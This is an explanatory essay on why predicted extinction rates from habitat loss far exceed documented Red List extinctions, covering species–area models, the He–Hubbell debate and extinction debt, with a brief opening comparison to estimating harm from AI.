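# Estimating large-scale harm when observation lags behind models: extinction rates and AI

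## Predicted and documented extinctions: the size of the gap

Ecologists estimate extinction rates in two main ways. They count the species that experts have looked for, failed to find and formally listed as extinct, or they calculate how many species should die out given how much habitat people have destroyed. Since the late 1970s, the calculations have produced figures in the tens of thousands of species a year, while the count has reached only about a thousand species in five centuries. Biologists, economists and statisticians have argued about the difference ever since. People who study harm from artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because projections, tests of what AI systems can do and records of actual incidents suggest very different amounts of harm.

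Extinctions caused by habitat loss are hard to measure because habitat loss, unlike hunting, works indirectly. When a farmer clears a forest, some plants and animals die with it, and the rest survive in what remains, in smaller populations that are often cut off from one another. A drought, a disease or a few failed breeding seasons can wipe out these populations decades later. Meadows (1993) described giant rainforest trees that still stand in cattle pasture after the bats, birds or insects that pollinated them have gone. Such a tree may live for a century but will never reproduce. One biologist Meadows knew called these trees "the living dead", but anyone surveying the pasture would have to count the species as present.

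Endemic species are the most exposed because they live only in the area under discussion, so no population elsewhere could replace them if the whole area were cleared.

### What the Red List counts

The usual source for the count is the Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains. Assessors place each species they examine in a category, from Least Concern through three "threatened" categories to Extinct, and a documented extinction is a species they have listed as Extinct. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) gives 873 since 1500, out of 105,732 species assessed by July 2019. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave 902 in December 2020, plus 80 species in the separate category Extinct in the Wild. A 2026 preprint, *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, puts the total at about 1,000 across all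 kingdoms of life. The list keeps growing, and Varona (2026), in *Tachan de la Lista Roja dos especies, pero otras peligran*, reports that it held 180,090 species after the December 2026 update, of which 50,633 are threatened.

Whether a thousand documented extinctions is a lot depends on the denominator. Pearce (2015), in *Global Extinction Rates*, divided about 800 documented extinctions by the 1.9 million described species and got less than 0.1 per cent. But assessors have never looked at most of those species. A better denominator is the exposure, which here means the number of species in which assessors could have recorded an extinction. ThePrint's figures give 902 extinctions out of 128,918 species, or 0.7 per cent. This is still a rough estimate, because assessors do not pick species at random.

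New listings are also a poor guide to when species died out. *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) describes the animals that the IUCN added to the Extinct category in July 2026. One is a moth from the Azores known from a single specimen, collected in 1903. The best-dated case is a snail from a Romanian thermal lake, which was listed ten years after its last captive individual died in June 2016. In the same update, the IUCN took two species off the extinct list, a Californian fly that was found in 2023 and a lake snail whose shells had reappeared. The number of additions in a given year therefore mostly reflects how much work assessors completed.

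### What the forecasters predicted

The most famous prediction comes from the British environmental scientist Norman Myers, in his 1979 book *The Sinking Ark*. The economist Julian Simon reprints the passage in *The Statistical Flummery About Species Loss*. It begins "Let us suppose" and has a million species disappearing in the last quarter of the century, an average of 40,000 a year. Myers meant that species of every kind, named or unnamed, would be gone by 2000.

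Meadows's reasoning starts with 5 to 6 million species on Earth, two-thirds of them in the tropics and half of those in rainforest, which makes 1.75 to 2 million rainforest species. If a third to a half of the forest is lost by 2000, and species disappear in direct proportion to the area, then 600,000 to 1 million rainforest species are lost. With up to 400,000 more lost elsewhere, a total of a million looks conservative. (Meadows converts this to more than 130 species a day, but a million over 25 years is about 110.) None of these steps uses a count of actual extinctions. The assumption of direct proportion produces especially high estimates, and by 1989 Myers himself had moved to a rule that predicts fewer extinctions, under which a habitat that loses 90 per cent of its area loses half its species. That rule is a version of the species–area relationship, the observation that larger areas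 hold more species, which most later estimates use.

Thomas Lovejoy, an American biologist, made the extinction forecast in *Global 2000*, a report to the US president published in 1980. He expected the planet to lose about 15 per cent of its species by 2000 with low deforestation, and perhaps 20 per cent with high deforestation. He estimated that there were 3 to 10 million species in total and that at least 500,000 to 600,000 would be lost over the two decades. That minimum fits only the low end of his estimate of total species, since the same percentages of 10 million would be 1.5 to 2 million. Simon also points out that the only published source for Lovejoy's key table was Myers's book, so the two forecasts do not corroborate each other.

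Paul and Anne Ehrlich's 1981 book *Extinction* is harder to match to a specific figure, because *Mass extinction*, an article from the late 1980s, summarises it together with forecasts by Myers, E. O. Wilson and others. According to that summary, several species of all kinds were already disappearing each day, the rate might reach several an hour by 2000, and the world could well lose between a quarter and a half of its species. The Ehrlichs' own figures may have been higher or lower.

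Pearce attributes the claim that "up to 150 species are lost" every day to scientists at the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, and links to a speech from May 2007. The figure covers all species and describes the present, with no forecast date. Pearce adds that this could amount to 10 per cent of species a decade. At 150 a day, the world would lose about 550,000 species in ten years, so the two figures agree only if there are roughly 5.5 million species. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a survey by more than a thousand experts, implied a maximum of 24 a day.

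Other widely repeated numbers are estimates that include species doomed to extinction but still alive, not counts of extinctions that have happened. What Is Missing?, an online archive of species loss, reproduces a 1991 *New York Times* article by William Stevens with an estimate of 50,000 species a year "being doomed to eventual extinction". In Grist, an environmental magazine, the Harvard biologist Wilson similarly described about 0.25 per cent of tropical forest species each year as extinct or "committed to early extinction". Lecture notes from the University of Connecticut (2016) give Wilson's estimate as 34 species a day from an assumed total of 5 million, which is also 0.25 per cent a year. But the notes say the species "go extinct daily" and do not mention that some are doomed but still alive.

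### How many species there are to lose

Each of these annual figures is a percentage extinction rate multiplied by a guess at the total number of species. Pearce reports estimates of that total from 2 million to 100 million, and the 2026 preprint uses a range from under 1.8 million to 163.2 million for animals alone. The table applies three published rates to three totals. The lowest rate comes from the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg (2002), whose book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* had attacked the high forecasts.

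| Rate of loss | Per year | If 2 million species exist | If 10 million | If 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lomborg: 0.7% in 50 years | 0.014% | 280 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Wilson, in Grist: all species | 0.1% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Lovejoy, high case: 20% in 20 years | 1% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Wilson's extinction rate is seven times Lomborg's, but applied to 10 million species it gives fewer extinctions a year than Lomborg's rate applied to 100 million. A figure for species lost per day is therefore close to meaningless without the assumed total number of species.

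*Nature and Human Society* (1997) recommends stating extinctions per species per year. That rate must then be compared with a baseline, the rate expected without people, and the choice of baseline greatly affects the result. Wilson put the prehuman rate very roughly at one extinction per million species per year, which would make Lomborg's 0.014 per cent a year about 140 times the baseline. Lomborg wrote that humans were causing extinctions at about 1,500 times the natural rate. If both of his numbers describe the same losses, his baseline was about a tenth of Wilson's.

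The gap between predicted and documented extinctions is much smaller when measured in rates than in raw counts. Myers predicted 40,000 extinctions a year, 20,000 times the Red List's count of a thousand in five centuries, or about two a year. But Myers's forecast of a million extinctions among 5 or 6 million species works out to roughly 0.7 per cent a year, which can be compared with rates for the groups biologists watch most closely. Heywood and Stuart, whom Simon quotes from a 1992 book commissioned by the IUCN, put known losses of birds and mammals at about one species a year. They calculated that the same rate among 30 million species would mean some 2,300 extinctions a year, or just under 0.01 per cent. Wilson's figure for observed bird extinctions is a little higher, at 0.01 to 0.03 per cent. By these estimates, Myers's forecast was roughly 25 to 100 times too high. This comparison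 assumes that beetles and mosses die out about as fast as birds, which nobody knows.

### The critics and the replies

Simon concluded that the forecasts had no scientific basis. He traced Myers's figure of 40,000 extinctions a year back through the book. Myers gave one known extinction every four years between 1600 and 1900, then about one a year after 1900. Myers next cited a news report of a 1974 gathering of scientists, which guessed that the rate for all species might have reached 100 a year, and then gave the 40,000 figure. Simon thought that many forecasters given only the first two numbers would project something close to the past rate. He conceded in a parenthesis that those two numbers covered mainly birds and mammals, while the later ones covered all species. That difference undermines any trend drawn through all four. Simon's policy conclusion was narrower than his rhetoric. He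 did not propose ignoring extinctions, but he saw no case yet for expensive protection without more analysis.

People cut down 99 per cent of Puerto Rico's primary forest, but the ecologist Ariel Lugo found nothing like the mass extinction that Myers's reasoning implied. The island was never as bare as that figure suggests, because coffee shade and regrowth kept total forest cover from falling below 10 to 15 per cent. Pearce, drawing on the former WWF director Claude Martin, reports that Puerto Rico lost seven native bird species, or 12 per cent, and that El Salvador, which lost 90 per cent of its forest, lost three forest bird species out of 508.

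Lomborg accepted that people were causing extinctions far above the natural rate, but disputed the magnitude. He called Lovejoy's figure of 20 per cent "wildly excessive", gave his own figure of 0.7 per cent over 50 years, and asked how much of a problem a loss of that size would be.

Myers answered Lomborg in Grist and called the 40,000 figure "strictly a first-cut assessment", which he had published mainly to get extinction onto scientific and political agendas. Myers thereby conceded much of what Simon had said about the number's origin. Lovejoy defended Myers without apology, saying that he "deserves credit for being the first to say that the number was large", according to a critic's letter in Scientific American's *Letters to the Editor*.

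Myers's stronger argument was that extinction is harder to prove than existence. A few specimens establish that a species exists, but someone has to search all of its range to establish that it doesn't. In Peninsular Malaysia, a four-year search for 266 species of freshwater fish found only 122, yet all 266 were still officially considered to exist. Myers wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a species nobody had seen for decades would count as extinct until somebody found it. This would certainly catch losses that the Red List misses. But it would also have counted the Guadalupe fur seal as extinct. Pearce notes that the seal "died out" a century ago and now numbers more than 20,000.

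The two sides could interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. On the Centinela ridge in Ecuador, the botanist Al Gentry found about 90 plant species that he knew from nowhere else, shortly before the last of the forest was cleared. Botanists later found 17 of them at other sites. Heywood and Stuart treated this as a warning against assuming extinction, while Myers asked about the remaining 73.

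In reply, Wilson estimated that ten or more bird species a year would be dying out if conservationists had not bred, guarded and managed the rarest ones. Including these species raised his rate to 0.1 per cent. He complained that Lomborg's rate, 0.014 per cent, was ten times lower than the most conservative expert estimate, but it is within Wilson's own range for observed bird extinctions. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much to add to the observed extinctions, both for species that people had rescued and for groups, such as freshwater molluscs, that get little protection.

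Some of the sharpest criticism came from ecologists. Nigel Stork, a rainforest ecologist, argued in 2009 that if the habitat calculations were correct, up to half of the planet's species would have disappeared in the previous 40 years. He found almost no data to support a current rate of even one species a day. Ecologists have also found that, in the best-known groups, documented losses alone far exceed the background rate. Pearce reports that Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues counted 477 vertebrate species lost since 1900, compared with about nine expected at the background rate.

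### Why the numbers might differ

The arguments above contain five possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

1. The model is wrong, and clearing a given area eliminates fewer species than the calculation assumes. In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), He and Hubbell argue that the standard method is biased upwards, in some cases by more than 160 per cent. An error of that size would be serious, but it means an estimate about 2.6 times too high, well short of 25.
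2. The losses have not happened yet. Ecologists call species that past damage has doomed but not yet killed an extinction debt.
3. The losses happened and nobody saw them. These are dark extinctions, usually of species that no scientist had described. How many there are depends on the detection probability, the chance that a loss which has occurred enters the record.
4. People prevented the losses, as Wilson argued for birds. This can't account for much among insects that nobody has named, let alone bred in captivity.
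5. The two numbers count different things. One covers all life and the other covers species that assessors have examined, or one includes doomed species and the other only dead ones.

What people can still do depends on which explanation accounts for most of the gap. Species in an extinction debt are still alive, and Stork has suggested that the delay leaves time to restore their habitat, whereas species lost to dark extinction are already gone. The Red List's count of 50,633 threatened species does not show which explanation matters most, because a threat category is only a measurable proxy for the harm itself. Some of those species will die out, some will recover as the Arabian oryx has, and a few may already be gone.

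## Turning habitat loss into a predicted number of extinctions

The simplest explanation for the gap between predicted and counted extinctions is that the model predicts too many. This is also the easiest explanation to check, because the model is a single equation with one number to choose.

### From lost area to lost species

Ecologists usually write the species–area relationship as

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species living in an area A. They fit the two constants, c and z, to survey data. The constant c depends on how rich the habitat is and on the units of area. The exponent z sets how fast the number of species rises with area. If z were 1, twice the forest would hold twice the species, and if z were 0, one hectare would hold as many as a whole country.

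Now suppose people destroy an area a. The habitat used to hold cA^z species, and the remaining area, A − a, should hold c(A − a)^z. Dividing the new number by the old one gives the share of species that survives, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share lost:

1 − (1 − a/A)^z

Much of the method's appeal is that the constant c cancels out, so a forecaster can predict the percentage of species lost without knowing how many there were. If z is 0.25, destroying half the habitat leaves 0.5^0.25, or 84 per cent, of the species, a loss of about 16 per cent. Destroying 90 per cent of the habitat leaves 56 per cent, a loss of about 44 per cent. Ecologists call this the backward method because it follows the curve back from a large area to a smaller one.

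| Habitat destroyed | Species lost, z = 0.15 | Species lost, z = 0.25 | Species lost, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 53% | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 99% |

The last column is the direct proportion that Meadows assumed. With smaller values of z, the early clearing costs few species and the late clearing costs many. At 0.25, the final tenth of the habitat is still enough for more than half the species. (Myers's later rule, that a habitat losing 90 per cent of its area loses half its species, implies a z of about 0.30.)

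Most extinction forecasts have set z at 0.25, according to Fattorini and Borges (2012) in *Species-area relationships underestimate extinction rates*. Pimm and Brooks (1997) explain the value in *The Sixth Extinction*. Counting species in larger and larger plots inside one continuous habitat gives a z of about 0.15, while comparing whole islands in an archipelago gives about 0.25. The island value is higher because a small island holds fewer species than a plot of the same size inside a forest. Animals and seeds keep arriving in the plot from the surrounding forest, so it contains some species that could not last there alone. Pimm and Brooks use the island value for cleared land because felling leaves patches of forest surrounded by farmland.

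Using the island value raises the predicted loss from 10 to 16 per cent when half the forest is cleared. It also assumes that the remaining fragments have had time to decline to the number of species found on islands. Just after the felling, a fragment still has the species of a piece of continuous forest. The decline may take a long time, and the equation does not specify how long.

ConservationBytes' *over estimating extinction rates* (2011), a blog post by an ecologist, points out that the basic equation also treats the land between fragments as uninhabitable and the fragments as undamaged up to their edges. The first error raises the predicted number of extinctions and the second lowers it. Koh and Ghazoul's 2010 correction adjusts z for how well each group of species tolerates the surrounding land and reduces the fragments' area to allow for damaged edges.

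Birds in southern Ontario show how much the surrounding land can matter. De Camargo and Currie (2015), in *Empirical investigation of why species–area relationships overestimate species losses*, compared 991 squares there, each covering 100 square kilometres. The number of forest bird species fell with forest area, following the usual power law. But the total number of bird species was highest where about half the natural cover was gone, because some open-country birds used the farmland. A forecaster who counted every cleared hectare as lost to every bird would have predicted a decline in squares that had gained species. The coffee shade in Puerto Rico presumably helped some forest birds similarly. However, the Ontario squares are snapshots of places with different amounts of clearing. They show which birds live where, and a bird missing from one square may be common in the next.

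### Which species to count

Applying the predicted percentage to the wrong list of species can cause a larger error than using the wrong z. An estimate of global extinctions should count only species found nowhere else, because clearing a region's forest cannot wipe out a species that also lives elsewhere. Pimm and Brooks compare Hawaii, eastern North America and Great Britain, which each have roughly 150 species of forest bird. All of Hawaii's species live only there, compared with 17 per cent of those in eastern North America and below 1 per cent of those in Britain. If people cleared half the forest in each place, the equation with z at 0.25 would predict about 24 global extinctions in Hawaii, four in eastern North America and probably none in Britain.

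Eastern North America became the test case because critics of the forecasts kept citing it. European settlers cleared an enormous area of forest there, but only four of the region's roughly 200 bird species died out. Pimm and Askins (1995), in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America*, examined where the birds lived and when the forest was cleared. They found that at most 28 species were largely confined to the region, and only those would have been at risk even if settlers had felled every tree.

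The timing matters because settlers cleared most of the forest at some point, but forest was growing back in some places while farmers were still clearing others. Fattorini and Borges, summarising the history, say that clearing peaked in 1872, when about half of the area forested in 1620 was still wooded. The table shows what the equation predicts from that 50 per cent loss for four different lists of birds.

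| Birds counted | Number of species | Predicted extinctions, z = 0.15 | Predicted extinctions, z = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds in the region | 200 | 20 | 32 |
| Forest birds | 160 | 16 | 25 |
| Largely confined to the region, upper estimate | 28 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Found only in the region's forests | 25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A forecast based only on endemic birds comes close to the four species that died out, whichever value of z is used, while one based on every bird is eight times too high. This strongly supports restricting the list to endemic species, and it was a serious mistake to apply 16 per cent to all the species in a forest.

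The case is a much weaker test of the equation itself. Published accounts disagree on how well the equation did. Pimm and Askins wrote that their calculations predicted fewer extinctions than had occurred, Pimm and Brooks wrote that the method predicted the four extinctions exactly, and Pimm has since put the prediction at 4.5, with a fifth species close to extinction. All three results can be obtained from the table. With numbers this small, chance alone could make a wrong z appear to fit. If each of 28 species had the 10 per cent risk that a z of 0.15 implies, four or more would still die out about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the four were the passenger pigeon and the Carolina parakeet, which people also shot in vast numbers, so clearing may not fully explain the extinctions.

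Pimm and Askins thought the low count was no reason to worry less about the tropics. Pimm and Brooks add that clearing a similar area of forest in the islands of Southeast Asia would wipe out nearly 600 bird species, because so many of the birds there live nowhere else.

### Finding the first individual and removing the last

Fangliang He, then at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and Stephen Hubbell of the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the method on different grounds in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*. They accepted that only endemic species count, but argued that the backward method gets the number of endemic species wrong.

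Ecologists build a species–area curve by starting at some point, enlarging the plot, and counting each species when they meet its first individual. A logger who clears outwards from the same point eliminates a species only when its last individual is gone. Extinctions therefore follow a different curve, the endemics–area relationship, which gives the number of species living entirely inside the cleared area.

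Suppose a tree species has N individuals, scattered at random over a forest of area A. As the plot grows, the trees divide the forest into N + 1 stretches of equal average size: one before the first tree, one between each tree and the next, and one after the last. So the expected areas are:

- to meet the first individual, A/(N + 1)
- to remove the last individual, NA/(N + 1)

On average, a surveyor finds a species with nine trees after covering a tenth of the forest, but a logger has to clear nine-tenths to eliminate it. For a species with N trees, the area for removal is N times the area for discovery. The two areas are equal only if the species has a single tree, in which case each is half the forest. He and Hubbell called the difference between these areas their key mathematical result, and held that it applies however a species is distributed.

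The inequality does not by itself prove any bias. The backward method assumes that a species disappears once the remaining forest is too small to contain it, not once an area of A/(N + 1) has been cleared. On average, this happens when only A/(N + 1) is left. By then the logger has cleared A − A/(N + 1) = NA/(N + 1), which is exactly the area needed to remove the last tree.

The same agreement appears when the calculation covers a whole community. Under random placement, the expected number of species in a plot of area a is

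S(a) = the sum, over all species, of 1 − (1 − a/A)^N

and the expected number confined to that plot is

E(a) = the sum, over all species, of (a/A)^N

where N is the number of individuals of each species. The first formula adds up the chances that at least one individual is inside the plot, and the second adds up the chances that all of them are. Putting the remaining area, A − a, into the first formula gives the total number of species minus E(a). The species missing from the remaining forest are the ones that lived only in the cleared part, as they have to be. Xubin Pan, a commenter on one of the blogs that took up the paper, noticed this and asked why the difference in sampling areas had no effect in the random case.

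He and Hubbell argue that the backward method predicts more extinctions than the number of species confined to the cleared area because individuals of a species clump together. Plants and animals are rarely scattered at random. Seeds fall near their parents, and suitable soil comes in patches. When individuals clump, the average areas for first meeting and last removal no longer add up to A in their calculations, and the two curves stop mirroring each other.

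They checked this against eight forest plots with mapped trees and against the ranges of 279 species of passerines, or perching birds, in the continental United States. Maps like these let researchers draw a boundary and count the species that live only inside it. Gewin reported in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, a news article from the week of publication, that the endemics–area curves matched the forest data closely and the species–area curves were too high.

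The size of the error can be worked out from three exponents. He and Hubbell give a fitted z of 0.174 for the species–area curve, the conventional 0.25, and a slope of 0.094 for the endemics–area curve, which goes into the same equation in place of z. For a loss of 25 per cent of the habitat:

| Exponent | Calculation | Species lost | Excess over the endemics–area figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094, endemics–area | 1 − 0.75^0.094 | 2.7% | – |
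| 0.174, fitted species–area | 1 − 0.75^0.174 | 4.9% | 83% |
| 0.25, conventional | 1 − 0.75^0.25 | 6.9% | 160% |

The 160 per cent figure attracted most of the attention. Nearly half of it comes from using a z value from the literature on islands, although the available data gave a lower one. It is also a ratio of small numbers. In a forest with 1,000 species, the forecast would be 69 extinctions, compared with 27 from the endemics–area curve. With 90 per cent of the habitat gone, the same exponents give species losses of 44 and 19 per cent, so the excess falls to about 125 per cent.

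Hubbell told Gewin that the backward method implicitly treats a species as doomed once it has lost even a few individuals. That can't be literally true, because clearing a quarter of a forest kills some individuals of almost every common tree species, yet the method predicts that 93 per cent of species will survive. But the endemics–area curve also makes an extreme assumption, that a species survives if even one individual is left outside the clearing. By that standard, the rainforest trees standing in cattle pasture, "the living dead" of Meadows's example, count as survivors.

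### Did the old predictions fail?

He and Hubbell wrote that estimates from the backward method were almost always much higher than observed extinctions, and they presented their result as the explanation for this known failure. Stuart Pimm replied that there was no failure to explain. In a comment on the ConservationBytes post, he called the paper "a sham", cited the birds of eastern North America, and listed other studies in which he thought predictions matched observations well. Brooks, Brook and colleagues (2011), including Pimm, objected in *Extinctions*, a letter to *Nature*, that He and Hubbell had not tested their claims against real data on global extinction or threat.

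That objection is fair, because counting the species confined to part of a map shows what would disappear if someone cleared that part, and nobody had cleared the eight plots. Pimm also seems overconfident, since four birds are weak evidence. Dov Sax, an ecologist at Brown University, told Gewin that the method had been "dead on" in a handful of cases but had not worked well in many others.

Fattorini and Borges looked for places where the equation had predicted too few losses. They compared its predictions with recorded losses for insects in Rome, where built-up land had spread over half of the study area by 1999, and for several other groups.

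| Group and place | Habitat lost | Predicted loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung-feeding scarab beetles, Rome | about 50% | 16% | 65% |
| Butterflies, Rome | about 50% | 16% | 45% |
| Darkling beetles, Rome | about 50% | 16% | 32% |
| Butterflies, Flanders | 39% | 12% | 30% |
| Forest dung beetles, Madagascar | about 50% | 10–16% | 43% |
| Birds, eastern North America | 50% | 10% | 14% |

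These cases show that recorded losses don't always fall short of the forecast, but they are less useful for judging the equation. The Roman and Flemish insects disappeared locally, and most of them presumably still live elsewhere. A city also loses dung beetles when cars replace livestock, however much green space it keeps. The Madagascan beetles are a better test because they are forest species found nowhere else. However, 22 of the 51 species are listed as "probably extinct" because an extensive search failed to find them, which is the kind of evidence that misled botanists at Centinela. The last row repeats the eastern North American case with the lower z, which changes the prediction for the same four birds from exact to an underestimate.

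Fattorini and Borges acknowledge that other causes may have contributed, and that their examples do not rule out overestimates elsewhere. Thomas and Williamson had raised other causes in an exchange with He and Hubbell, who accepted in *He and Hubbell reply* (2012) that many things besides habitat loss cause extinction. This makes every comparison of forecast and record harder to interpret. If hunting, disease or introduced predators caused some of the extinctions, a forecast based on area could match the total but be wrong about how many were due to clearing.

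In 2004, Chris Thomas and colleagues applied the species–area equation to climate change in *Extinction risk from climate change*. They estimated how much of each species' range would still have a suitable climate in 2050 and treated the lost range like cleared habitat. They concluded that, under mid-range warming, 15 to 37 per cent of the species in their sample would be "committed to extinction" by then. A bias in the backward method would also bias those figures. Thomas and Williamson replied in *Extinction and climate change* (2012) that He and Hubbell's own species–area estimates were biased and their data unsuitable for calculating extinction risk. They added that the case for high risks from warming also rests on estimates made without species–area curves, and on changes already visible in wild species.

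### Clearing from the middle and clearing from the edge

Within days, Bob O'Hara raised the mathematical objection in a post on the blog Occam's Typewriter, *Species-area relationships don’t overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). The calculation by He and Hubbell used circles for both the area in which a species is first met and the area that contains its last individual. But if the cleared land is a circle, the land that remains has a hole in it and can't also be a circle. O'Hara illustrated this by asking readers to cut a circle out of a flat sheet of paper so that a circle was left, which is impossible.

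The shape of the remaining habitat matters a great deal when individuals clump, but makes no difference when they are scattered at random. If only the middle of a region is cleared, the remaining habitat still reaches every corner, so it includes clumps that a compact plot of the same area would miss. A species–area curve built from compact plots therefore overestimates extinctions in that landscape. O'Hara showed that the two methods must agree if the calculation uses the true shape of what remains, because the chance that a species lives only in the cleared part equals the chance that it is absent from the rest.

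Pereira and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2012 that He and Hubbell's conclusion was not general, because the spatial pattern of habitat destruction could change the result. He and Hubbell replied that this was unsubstantiated. That summer, *Estimating species extinction rates* (He, Yang and Hubbell 2012) presented simulations in which the overestimate grew as species' distributions became more clumped, whatever the pattern of clearing.

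A more productive exchange followed in *Ecology*. In a comment on *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, Axelsen, Roll, Solow and Stone separated two steps that the earlier letters had mostly treated as one. A forecaster first uses the curve to predict how many species are endemic to the threatened habitat, then assumes that all of them die out if the habitat is lost. Most critics had disputed He and Hubbell's interpretation of the mismatch between forecasts and observed extinctions. Axelsen and colleagues examined the first step, the count of endemics, and defended the backward method.

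In *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*, He and Hubbell (2013) conceded that the backward method gives the right answer if the species count comes from the actual remaining land. But a forecaster who had that count would hardly need the method. They wrote that in practice researchers don't have the count and substitute a power law, which makes the equation incorrect unless the species are distributed at random. They advised against using the equation at all. This is a better argument than the one about first and last individuals because it shows which step introduces the error.

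*On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) showed that the two methods apply to different ways of clearing a region. He and Hubbell's endemics–area method gives the losses from outward clearing, which starts inside the region and spreads towards the edges, leaving a frame of habitat. The backward method, whose curve is built from compact plots, gives the losses from inward clearing, which starts at the edges and leaves a compact block in the interior. Each method is correct for its own landscape, provided that species die out immediately.

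Which direction eliminates more species depends on where their ranges lie. Keil and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| How species' ranges are arranged | Which clearing eliminates more species |
|---|---|
| Scattered at random in separate pieces | Neither |
| In one piece each, packed into a corner of the region | Inward |
| In one piece each, placed at random but entirely inside the region | Outward |
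| In one piece each, placed at random and cut off by the region's boundary | Inward |

The third row is a counterexample to the "always" in He and Hubbell's title. When every range has to fit entirely inside the region, ranges overlap most in the middle, so clearing that starts there eliminates more species than clearing that starts at the edge. The backward method then gives the lower figure. He and Hubbell probably missed this in their simulations because their theory deals with individuals in small plots, while Keil and colleagues moved whole ranges around a continent.

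Results for real ranges were usually closer to what He and Hubbell had found. Keil and colleagues used range maps for amphibians, birds and mammals to simulate clearing in nine squares on four continents, each about 2,200 kilometres across. Inward clearing eliminated the most species, outward clearing fewer, and randomly scattered clearing the fewest. For amphibians, many of which have small ranges, inward clearing removed species almost in proportion to area, which is the assumption that made the early forecasts so high.

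The near-proportional loss does not show that those forecasts were right, because many of the ranges extend outside the square and a species that disappears from it may survive elsewhere. Keil and colleagues make the same criticism of He and Hubbell's plots. A small plot inside a large forest contains only part of the range of nearly every species in it, so a tree species lost from the plot usually still grows outside. Neither analysis included an observed extinction.

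In their statistical models, switching from inward to outward clearing affected predicted losses more than anything else they measured, including differences in average range size, one of the best-known predictors of extinction risk. A forecast therefore needs to state the pattern of clearing as well as the percentage of habitat destroyed. Real clearing is usually a mixture, with farmland advancing from one side while towns and mines spread from within. Chisholm, Lim and colleagues, in *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes*, later derived upper and lower limits on the immediate loss for any pattern of clearing. Reporting these limits is probably more honest than reporting a single figure.

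Ecologists have settled the mathematical part of the dispute. The number of species found only on the cleared land and the number present on the remaining land must add up to the total. A power law fitted to compact plots will give wrong values for both when the remaining habitat has a different shape. When clearing is scattered and leaves pieces of habitat throughout a region, the immediate losses should be well below what such a curve predicts.

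### Immediate losses and eventual losses

All of this concerns species that go extinct as soon as their habitat is destroyed. Pimm thought their number was the wrong quantity to calculate, and gave an example that is reproduced on Southern Fried Science, a marine biology blog. If loggers felled all the forest in eastern North America except Rock Creek Park, in Washington, D.C., few species would be extinct the next morning, because so many live in the park. Far more would die out eventually, since the park could not support their small populations for long. Pimm thought He and Hubbell had calculated the number of immediate extinctions very elegantly, but that conservationists needed the number of eventual extinctions.

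The bird extinctions support Pimm on this point, though they can't determine the value of z. He says that the settlers did not destroy the entire range of any bird species. The endemics–area method would therefore have predicted no extinctions, but four species died out.

He and Hubbell claimed less about delayed extinctions than the coverage suggested. They called the extinction debt "as currently defined" largely a sampling artefact, because ecologists had inferred it from the mismatch between a biased forecast and the observed losses. If the forecast is too high, the shortfall is not evidence that the missing extinctions are still to come. But they said they had not disproved extinction debt, and they warned against complacency about habitat loss. Fangliang He told Gewin that no method yet existed to describe the debt. He, Yang and Hubbell later said that the backward method estimates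 imminent extinctions, not committed ones.

Pimm and Brooks prefer the island value of z because they use the equation to estimate committed extinctions, meaning those that habitat loss will eventually cause. They report that its predictions also came close to the number of *threatened* bird species in Southeast Asia's islands and in the Atlantic Forest of South America, although those species are not yet extinct. The two camps used different values of z in the same formula to estimate different things. A z of 0.25 can be too high for extinctions immediately after habitat loss and still be about right, or too low, for the eventual total.

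Matias, Gravel and colleagues simulated the whole sequence in *Estimates of species extinctions from species–area relationships strongly depend on ecological context*, using a grid of 40,000 cells that could each hold one individual. They let artificial species compete and spread until the community settled down, destroyed part of the grid, and ran the model until it settled again. The species–area method always predicted more losses than the endemics–area method, as He and Hubbell would expect, but both consistently predicted fewer than finally occurred. The species and landscape were invented, and the size of the shortfall depended on how the species competed and which cells were destroyed. Still, the simulations show that the higher of two estimates can be too low.

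Dividing the old forecasts by 2.6 would therefore not correct them. That factor compares two estimates of immediate losses, whereas Lovejoy forecast losses over twenty years and Wilson's figure included species "committed to early extinction". Checking either forecast against recorded extinctions requires knowing how quickly doomed species die out.

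## How long species persist after their habitat is lost

Species can survive for generations in a habitat that has become too small to support them. Tilman, May and colleagues called these delayed extinctions a debt, "a future ecological cost of current habitat destruction", in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). Their model showed that even common species could go extinct this way.

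The model treats a landscape as a large number of sites that species colonise and lose. For a single species, Meyer (2018), in *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration*, writes it as

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

where p is the share of sites the species occupies, D is the share people have destroyed, c is how readily the species colonises empty sites, and m is the rate at which it dies out in the sites it holds. In the long run the species settles at a share of 1 − D − m/c. It survives only if D is smaller than 1 − m/c, which is also the share it occupied before anyone cleared anything. So a species that used to occupy 60 per cent of the landscape will die out if people destroy 60 per cent of it, even if they leave the other 40 per cent untouched.

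A species may take a very long time to die out after habitat loss dooms it, and it lasts longest when the loss was only just enough to doom it. Suppose the colonisation rate c is 0.25 a year and the local extinction rate m is 0.1 a year, so that the species is doomed once 60 per cent of its sites are destroyed. If people destroy 70 per cent of the sites, the population, once it is sparse, shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year and halves every 28 years. If they destroy 61 per cent, it halves about every 277 years.

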